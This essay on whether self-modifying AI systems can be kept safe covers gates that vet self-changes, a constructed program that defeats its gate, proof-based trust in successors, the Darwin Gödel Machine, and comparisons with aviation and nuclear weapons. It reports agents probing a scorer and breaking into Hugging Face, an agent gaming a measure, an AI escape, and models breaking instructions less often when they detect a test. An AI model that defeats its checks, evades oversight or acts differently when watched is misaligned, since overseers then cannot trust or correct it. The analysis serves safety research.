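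The size and timing of the adjustments mattered too. Jacobson's rule allows only small increases and makes each computer wait for the result. The fund's program could double its selling rate from one minute to the next, before the market had absorbed its earlier sales. Projection restricts an adaptive controller in a similar way, but its limits must be safe in every condition the machine may meet, and the MH-96's upper limit was not.

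An outside limit can protect a system whose own signal has failed, as long as the limit does not depend on that signal. The exchange's pause stopped every trader, whatever their programs had calculated. A router with a full queue discards packets whether or not the senders have slowed down, and the lost packets also signal the senders to slow down. Adams could have lowered the MH-96's gain himself, but he would have had to diagnose a hidden fault in the 17 seconds between the start of the oscillation and the break-up.

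## Can a system's changes to itself be checked before they take effect?

The X-15's adaptive controller could change its gain but not the rule for adjusting that gain. A self-modifying system can rewrite such rules, including any that its designers meant as safeguards. One precaution is a *gate*, a check that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect.

Even a very accurate gate may not be accurate enough if it has to check many harmful changes. A gate that wrongly passes one harmful change in 1,000 has about a 63 per cent chance of passing at least one of 1,000 harmful changes. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the gate could pass only about one in 100,000. By the 3/t rule, showing that it was this accurate would take a test with about 300,000 harmful changes, none of which got through. The test changes would also have to resemble the ones the system will propose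 later, which nobody has seen yet.

### A program that defeats its gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can judge every proposed replacement for a program correctly. In the proof, a program's true score is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when run on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The gate compares the current program with a proposed replacement and must always finish with an answer. It should accept every replacement with a higher true score and reject all others.

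1. Let the current program output 0, so that its score is 0.
2. Write a replacement that begins by running the gate on the current program and on the replacement's own code. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
3. If the gate accepts, the replacement outputs 0. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.
4. An accepted replacement therefore scores 0 and is no improvement, while a rejected one scores 1 and would have been an improvement. The gate is wrong in both cases.

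Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. But their proof also shows how to build the program that defeats a given gate, and the same method works against a search procedure, whose task seems easier. The procedure only has to pick one improvement from a list, if the list contains any, rather than judge every proposal, and it is allowed to read the code that generates the list. It can still fail, because the list may contain one program that outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 otherwise, along with others that are not improvements.

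Adding randomness doesn't help. If a gate flipped coins and was wrong at most a third of the time on any proposal, one could work through every possible sequence of flips and take the more likely answer. The result would be a gate that is never wrong, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write the program that defeats it, but the gate's decisions gradually reveal how it works. This matters in practice because the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their scorer worked.

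Like the theorem about a perfect guard, this one doesn't rule out a gate that rejects every unproved change, although Moser and colleagues show that such a gate will miss infinitely many real improvements. The theorem also doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, but that doesn't show the person would decide well.

Gumbau Mezquita similarly shows that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying program, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next change. He concludes that automatic certification can last only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. He adds that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own.

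This conclusion is too strong for some safety properties. The seL4 proof would still hold if a program running on the kernel repeatedly rewrote itself, as long as the kernel stayed the same. Gumbau Mezquita's argument is stronger for properties such as "does no harm", which depend on everything the system does.

### What a limited check can guarantee

Moser and colleagues also show how to restore a guarantee. Their gate runs each program for a fixed number of steps and considers a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. A program counts as successful only if it outputs 1 before its time runs out. The gate runs the current program, then each proposal in turn, and returns the first proposal that does better. The gate always finishes, accepts only proposals with a higher measured score, and finds one if the list contains any.

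The self-referring program no longer works against this gate, because it would have to run the whole check inside itself. That takes longer than the time allowed for one program, so the program would score 0.

However, the guarantee covers only the measured score, and Moser and colleagues prove that the true score can fall while the measured score rises. The table shows their construction applied to ten tasks with a time limit.

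| Version | Right in time | Right but too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 change | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| After 2 changes | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| After 5 changes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each change makes the program quick at one more task and useless at another. All five changes meet the gate's criterion, so it is correct to accept them, but the program ends up half as good. None of the versions refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it.

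The starting point is artificial, because few developers would begin with a perfect program that scored zero on their own test. But the same trade could happen less obviously in a program that did well on both measures. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost answers. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of the longer tests.

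### Statistical judgement and proof

A gate that rejected everything would be safe but useless. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint by a single author, asks whether a gate can limit the total risk and still let a system go on improving. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is harmful, and aₙ the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires that

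δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite.

The first condition can hold even if the changes never end, for example if the risk δₙ halves with each change. But Scrivens proves that if δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, for some p greater than 1, a statistical classifier must become so strict that it accepts only a limited number of safe changes in total. The proof assumes that some safe and harmful changes look alike to the classifier.

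A numerical example in the preprint shows how severe the limit can be. The classifier scores each change, and the scores of harmful changes form a bell curve, while those of safe changes form an identical curve one standard deviation higher. The system proposes a million changes, and the values of δ may add up to at most 1, so the gate can accept a harmful change only one time in a million. Its threshold must therefore be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average harmful change, which is 3.75 above the average safe change. Even if all million proposals were safe, the gate would accept at most about 87 of them.

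Scrivens compares this with about 500,000 for a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. The preprint's example is a robot that keeps its distance from obstacles. Suppose it never comes closer than 1 metre, and changing its settings by one unit can move its path by at most 10 metres. Any change of less than 0.1 units is then safe. The gate only has to measure the size of each change, and it never accepts a harmful one if the 10-metre figure is right.

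The comparison between 87 and 500,000 depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. The 500,000 is half of the million steps, but in Scrivens's tests the proof-based gate accepted only 35 per cent of changes to a small language model, GPT-2, and 29 per cent of changes to a controller with 240 parameters. Those rates would still give far more than 87, but the calculation treats every safe change as an improvement.

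The overlap between the two curves matters even more. If they were five standard deviations apart instead of one, the same formula would let the classifier accept nearly 600,000 changes, more than the proof-based gate. Scrivens reports separations of less than 0.1 in three physical systems, which would make the classifier even worse than in the example. But a classifier could also measure the size of a change and accept only small changes near the verified design, where none are harmful. The theorem assumes that safe and harmful changes overlap everywhere, so it would not apply to such a classifier. The proof-based gate's advantage therefore comes from knowing which measurement separates safe changes from harmful ones.

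Small changes also add up. The gate's safety proof covers only designs within a certain distance of one verified design. By Scrivens's calculations, only about two to 12 training steps fit within that distance for the language models considered, after which someone has to verify a new starting point. A single proof could therefore cover 500,000 small variations on one design, but not that many improvements built on top of one another.

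The GPT-2 test was also a weak test of safety. Scrivens counted a change as safe if the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its earlier value. The bound on how fast perplexity could change was estimated from samples and multiplied by five for caution, rather than proved. All 50 changes tested inside the permitted region were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it, which the gate would have rejected.

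Scrivens also notes some exceptions to the theorem. If δₙ falls slowly enough, a classifier may meet both conditions, although improvements would then come very slowly. A classifier may also be good enough for a system that makes no more than about 100 changes. The preprint's advice to build gates on proof is reasonable for properties that engineers can prove, but it doesn't help with properties that nobody can define.

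### Trusting a successor

Relying on proof causes another difficulty when a system is to replace itself with a version that will make its own decisions. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it is evaluating a faster successor that will follow the same rule and use the same proof system. The machine's simplest justification for the switch would be that the successor will act only on proofs, that whatever the proof system proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

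The machine can't justify the claim that everything its proof system proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can already prove X. Let X be the statement that opening a certain valve is safe. To show that its successor's future proof of X can be trusted, the machine must already be able to prove X itself. If it could show this for every possible proof, it could show it for a proof that 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

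The machine would therefore have to prove in advance that each action its successor might take is safe. This defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor, whose actions the machine often can't predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 and called it the *Löbian obstacle*.

A machine can vouch for a successor that uses a weaker system of proof than its own, but each generation then has to be weaker than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, which could mean limiting the parts of its code that a machine may rewrite. It also proposes having the machine reason about what it is entitled to assert rather than what is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory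 when an agent can reason about itself in this way, and proposes two that do not.

Another approach is to give up certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. They sketch proofs that certain agents, which choose whatever they expect to work out best, would have no reason to modify themselves. The proofs assume that an agent's results depend only on what it does, not on how it decides. One proof also assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent then trusts its later decisions mainly because the proof assumes they are good.

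It is unclear how much the Löbian obstacle matters for present AI. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning, not logic, and language models don't choose their actions by proof. The obstacle also doesn't stop people from using a fixed proof checker, since they can have their own reasons to trust it. The obstacle would matter again if the system were allowed to replace the checker.

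Supporters of this research argue that a system that changed itself a billion times would need to be extremely confident in each change. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the risk from each change could be no more than about one in 100 billion. Ordinary testing could never show that a risk was that low, but a system that made fewer changes could accept a higher risk from each.

### Tests in place of proofs

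In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a system that may rewrite any part of its own program, but only after it has proved that the change is useful. As he explains in *Goedel Machines*, it ignores any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Nobody has made this practical, because it is almost never possible to prove that a change to a modern AI system will help. For instance, giving a programming agent an extra tool may help one model and hinder another.

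In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests. They started with one programming agent, built on a language model that stayed fixed throughout. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those that had scored well and had few descendants. That agent analysed records of its failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The system then tested the new version on ten programming tasks and, if it could still edit code, on a larger set.

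After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included more precise editing tools and a routine that made several attempts and chose the best. When the original agent made all the changes and never improved itself, progress soon slowed. With a different language model, the final agent solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the original solved 19 per cent. These gains are large, but the figures come from the developers.

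The Darwin Gödel Machine's test for accepting changes is much looser than the tests in the theorems. An agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system deliberately keeps these weaker agents because some had much better descendants. On SWE-bench, the line that led to the best agent included two drops in score, so a test that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that line.

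The test scores were also noisy. On a sample of 60 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 40 per cent will often score 6 points too high or too low, so the test can't reliably detect a small improvement. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate the winner's ability. The Polyglot results show signs of this. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent, but on the full set the best agent reached only 30.7 per cent. In a separate experiment, an agent gamed the measure instead of fixing the fault that the measure was supposed to detect.

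Zhang and colleagues had safeguards besides the gate. The agents worked in sandboxes under time limits, and the archive recorded every change, so people could inspect the changes or go back to an earlier version. The agents could not change the language model, the archive or the procedure for choosing parents. A bad version that got in only wasted some computing time, because nobody was using the agents for real work. The calculation with 1,000 harmful changes is much more worrying when each accepted change goes straight into use and nobody can undo its effects.

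In later systems, more of the process can change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the results of all of an agent's descendants to guide the search, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Changing tools during a task leaves less opportunity to check the change separately before it takes effect.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes changes to them, which was fixed in the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine. The agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their performance. They matched the earlier system's gains in programming and did better than it at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Agents developed on those two tasks were also good at producing agents that graded mathematics. But the language models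 and the tests stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parent agents in the main experiments. The researchers say they have not shown unlimited or accelerating improvement.

### Who checks the AI companies' changes?

AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to make the September ratings.

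OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the company's systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

People therefore still help check changes before they take effect, but they may struggle to keep up. If an AI proposed 1,000 changes a day and each took ten minutes to review, the work would require about 21 full-time reviewers. A large company could afford that. But the reviewers, like the driver of Uber's test car, would be watching for rare mistakes by a machine that was usually right. Changes made through training are even harder to review, because nobody can read a model's numbers as they would read code. Those changes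 have to be checked mostly by testing how the new model behaves.

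## Which complex systems have been kept under control, and would the same conditions hold for self-improving AI?

When people can't prove a change is safe or find its faults by reading the design, they have to learn from how the system behaves. Commercial aviation has done this for longer than almost any other industry, and jet travel is now hundreds of times safer than in 1959. Nuclear weapons are another success, since no accident with one has caused a nuclear explosion. Both are strong evidence that control doesn't require perfection, but the conditions that made these successes possible may not hold for AI.

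### The airline record

According to Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than five by 1969. In July 2026 ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, reported a 2025 rate of 0.11 per million for scheduled flights, or about one fatal accident in nine million flights. The rate has fallen roughly 300-fold since 1959, though the two counts cover somewhat different aircraft.

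The risk to each passenger has fallen too. MIT News' *Study* gives estimates by MIT professor Arnold Barnett, who counts deaths from attacks as well as accidents.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

Fatal airline accidents are now so rare that one year's figures are weak evidence about safety. ICAO counted ten in 2024 and four in 2025. If the risk had been the same in both years, 14 accidents would have split at least that unevenly about 18 per cent of the time. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash in 2025 killed 260 people. ICAO (2025) gives 72 deaths for 2023.

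Accident counts also depend on definitions. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 2025. Airbus and Boeing each counted three, partly because they left out the Air India crash in June, whose cause investigators had not yet determined. IATA's five-year averages, which are steadier, improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25.

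### What made flying safer

An international treaty requires countries to investigate serious accidents and report what they find, so that manufacturers and regulators everywhere can act on it. For example, many early jets flew into mountains in working order because their crews did not know where they were. Jets that entered service from 1980 had better navigation displays and, later, a system that warns of high ground. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports that this third generation of jets has had 87 per cent fewer such fatal accidents per flight than the second. In the fourth generation, which began with the Airbus A320 in 1988, computers stop the pilot from exceeding safe limits, and fatal losses of control are 91 per cent less frequent than in the third.

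In the decade to 2025, third-generation jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and fourth-generation jets had 0.04. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Airlines with weaker safety practices may also be more likely to fly the older jets. The first two generations had rates of 2.45 and 1.11, but those figures come from earlier decades, when training was also worse.

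Technology can't be the whole explanation. Barnett found that the risk per boarding in 2018–22 was 36.5 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest, although airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers. Much of the gap probably comes from training, maintenance and government oversight. From the 1970s, for instance, airlines began teaching crews to share information and to challenge a captain who was making a mistake.

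Aviation also changes slowly. In 2025, 37 years after the first fourth-generation jet, the A320, entered service, jets of that generation made only 59 per cent of flights. Regulators approve each new type before it carries passengers, and a fault they miss has time to appear while few of the aircraft are flying.

Aviation accidents are investigated less thoroughly than the industry's reputation suggests. IATA found that countries had completed only 63 per cent of the required reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023. The industry has also learned its lessons from accidents that killed many people. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) records 645 fatal accidents since 1959, with more than 30,000 deaths on board.

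### The 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high relative to the airflow. The 737 MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

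The Anchorage Daily News (2019) reports that a replacement sensor on the Lion Air jet differed by 21 degrees from the one on the other side. MCAS kept pushing the nose down to correct a problem that didn't exist. The same fault had appeared on the previous day's flight, but that crew switched off the motor MCAS was using to tilt the tail, flew by hand and landed safely. The aircraft therefore had a safe state to fall back on, but Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the next crew did not use the switches.

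Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that competition from a new version of the A320 led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

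The industry also failed to learn quickly enough from the first crash. After that crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before the software was ready. Regulators then grounded the fleet, for 20 months in the United States. World of Aviation quotes Boeing's promise that MCAS would compare readings from both sensors in future.

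Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the rules. If so, the best safety system in transport approved a design in which one faulty sensor could cause a crash. The system eventually corrected the mistake, and Boeing's figures show no further 737 MAX destroyed in an accident up to the end of 2025.

### How nuclear weapons avoid exploding by accident

Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, attributes the absence of accidental nuclear detonations to isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. *Isolation* puts a barrier between the detonators and any stray electricity. *Incompatibility* means that the switch that lets current through this barrier responds only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. American designs have used a sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds. A random sequence would match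 it about once in 17 million tries (2²⁴), and a wrong pulse locks the switch. *Inoperability* means that a part essential to detonation fails before the barrier does, for example by melting in a fire, so the weapon cannot detonate.

The designers did not have to foresee how each accident would happen, because a burning truck and a crashed bomber both melt the same component. They also used simple mechanical parts instead of software, because engineers can analyse and test such parts far more thoroughly.

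Earlier weapons came closer to disaster. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to arm it. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. In crashes at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and at Thule in 1968, the conventional explosives in bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Leveson cites both crashes as cases in which prevention worked, but the United States did not introduce the full set of three measures until the late 1970s. The bombs in those crashes relied mainly on an older rule that an explosion starting at any one point in the conventional charge must not set off a nuclear one.

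The accident record alone can't show how safe nuclear weapons are. The American defence department listed 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, some of them with bombs that lacked their nuclear core. Even if all 32 could have caused a nuclear explosion, the fact that none did would support only a claim that the chance was below about 9 per cent per accident. The design requirement was one in a million. Confidence that later weapons meet it comes mostly from physics and from tests in which engineers burned, dropped and crushed the parts.

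Preventing an accidental launch is harder because it depends on people and computers to interpret warnings. In 1979 a training exercise loaded into an American warning computer looked like a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip produced another false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. Leveson describes a different kind of error, in which a navy pilot on a test fired what he thought was a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead. Every part worked as its designers intended, but an antenna was in the way, so the software chose a live missile in a better position.

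Leveson does not think this success will carry over to AI. She writes that avoiding software in critical functions "will not be possible going forward", and that nobody can currently make AI trustworthy enough for nuclear command systems. Her essay dates from 2019, but neural networks are still much harder to analyse than a mechanical switch.

### The conditions behind these successes

| Condition | Airliners | Safety devices in nuclear weapons |
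|---|---|---|
| A bounded task | Fly between airports within known limits of speed, height and weight | Block every signal except one |
| A design that stays put | Models fly for decades, and regulators approve changes | The parts cannot alter themselves |
| Survivable failures that teach | A crash kills people, but others can investigate it | Weapons burned or fell without a nuclear explosion |
| Time to intervene | Crews usually have minutes, and regulators can ground a fleet | The devices act without help |
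| A safe state | Land, if necessary with some systems switched off | A dud weapon |

The 737 MAX crashed when some of these conditions no longer held. Boeing had changed the design without telling pilots about MCAS, and the crews had little time to work out what was wrong.

An AI company could meet the first two conditions by giving a model a narrow job and freezing its design. But a self-improving system's design changes by definition, and a general system's task is not bounded. The other three conditions might still hold, depending on how capable the system becomes and how fast.

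### The case for gradual improvement

Yann LeCun, who considers the risks manageable, often compares AI safety with the safety of jet engines. Nobody in the 1930s could have explained how to make a jet engine reliable enough to carry passengers across an ocean, and no general theorem proves that today's engines are safe. Engineers made them reliable over decades by testing them, finding faults and improving the design. LeCun expects human-level AI to arrive just as gradually, after systems closer to the intelligence of a rat or a cat, with better safeguards at each stage.

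The airline record supports part of this argument. Anyone who concluded from the 1959 accident rate that safe jet travel was impossible would have been wrong. But the record shows what happened once people could learn from failures, so it can't show that they will be able to learn from failures with AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader version of the argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society greatly. Before a new AI method has much effect, it has to become a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work. They expect this to take longest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and customers there demand evidence.

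They also argue that people can keep control of AI without making it perfectly safe in itself. They recommend familiar tools such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. They think a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would make smaller mistakes first, so nobody would trust it with anything important.

That argument is good for incompetent systems but weaker for a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release, which assumes that developers can detect it in time.

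### The case for a single chance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that people learn from mistakes, but they object that people can experiment freely only on an AI too weak to overpower them. The methods developed on weak systems then have to work the first time an AI is strong enough to overpower people, under conditions that nobody has been able to test. If the methods fail, people may not survive to learn from the failure.

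The nuclear devices are a partial answer to this. Their designers also had to prevent a disaster from happening even once, and they learned from tests and lesser accidents. But they knew what conditions a fire or a crash would produce and could test real parts under those conditions. Nobody can yet test a safeguard against a superintelligence. An accidental nuclear explosion would also have been a catastrophe for only one region, and people elsewhere could then have changed the design.

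Roman Yampolskiy's rejection of partial safety also has some force here. Aviation's rate of one fatal accident in nine million flights is excellent, but there were still four fatal accidents in 2025. If an AI had 10,000 opportunities a year to cause a global catastrophe and failed at the same rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century would be about 10 per cent. Giving the AI far fewer opportunities or lowering its failure rate would reduce this risk.

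### Where they disagree about the facts

The two sides disagree partly about speed. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months, which suggests that AI development can change much faster than aircraft fleets do. People still supervise that work, so the estimate doesn't show that AI is improving without human direction, but it gives less reason to expect that people will have decades to learn.

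Slow adoption by customers would not help much with this problem. AI companies use new models in their own research before selling them, and one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for hospitals and power stations, which can wait for evidence, than for the laboratories where self-improvement would begin.

The companies can still choose to slow down. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, though this was far shorter than the 20 months for which American regulators grounded the 737 MAX. An AI company that pauses may also worry that its rivals are continuing, whereas grounding an aircraft doesn't give competing airlines a more capable one.

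People also disagree about whether failures can be reversed. The known failures have been survivable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments of 2025, researchers could return to any earlier version of an agent, and in July 2026 Hugging Face cut off the agents that had broken in. These cases are good news about present systems and support the view that warnings can come before a catastrophe. They are weak evidence about more capable systems, because any AI that people have stopped was weak enough for them to stop.

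Even a small chance of irreversible failure would undermine the comparison with aviation. If each of the 645 fatal jet accidents had carried a one in 1,000 chance of ending air travel for good, the industry would have had only about a 52 per cent chance of surviving them all (0.999⁶⁴⁵). An industry can learn from its accidents only if it can recover from almost all of them, so AI developers would have to learn mainly from near misses and tests, as the weapons engineers did.

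The hardest question is whether lessons from early systems apply to later ones. Some have carried over. OpenAI's changes after July 2026 helped it notice the September escape much sooner. But its first repairs in July quickly failed, and Anthropic's checks did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave. Better monitoring seems to carry over between models more reliably than confidence in a model's behaviour.

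In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against secretly breaking its instructions. In their tests, the rate of such behaviour fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained model also commented more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that models secretly broke instructions less often when they treated the situation as a test. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, whereas an airliner flies the same way whether or not it is being inspected.

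Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers discovered this by measuring exhaust on the road, where the software did not detect a test. AI developers can likewise monitor models in real use and disguise their tests. But the Volkswagen software followed a fixed rule, while a more capable AI may get better at recognising disguised tests.
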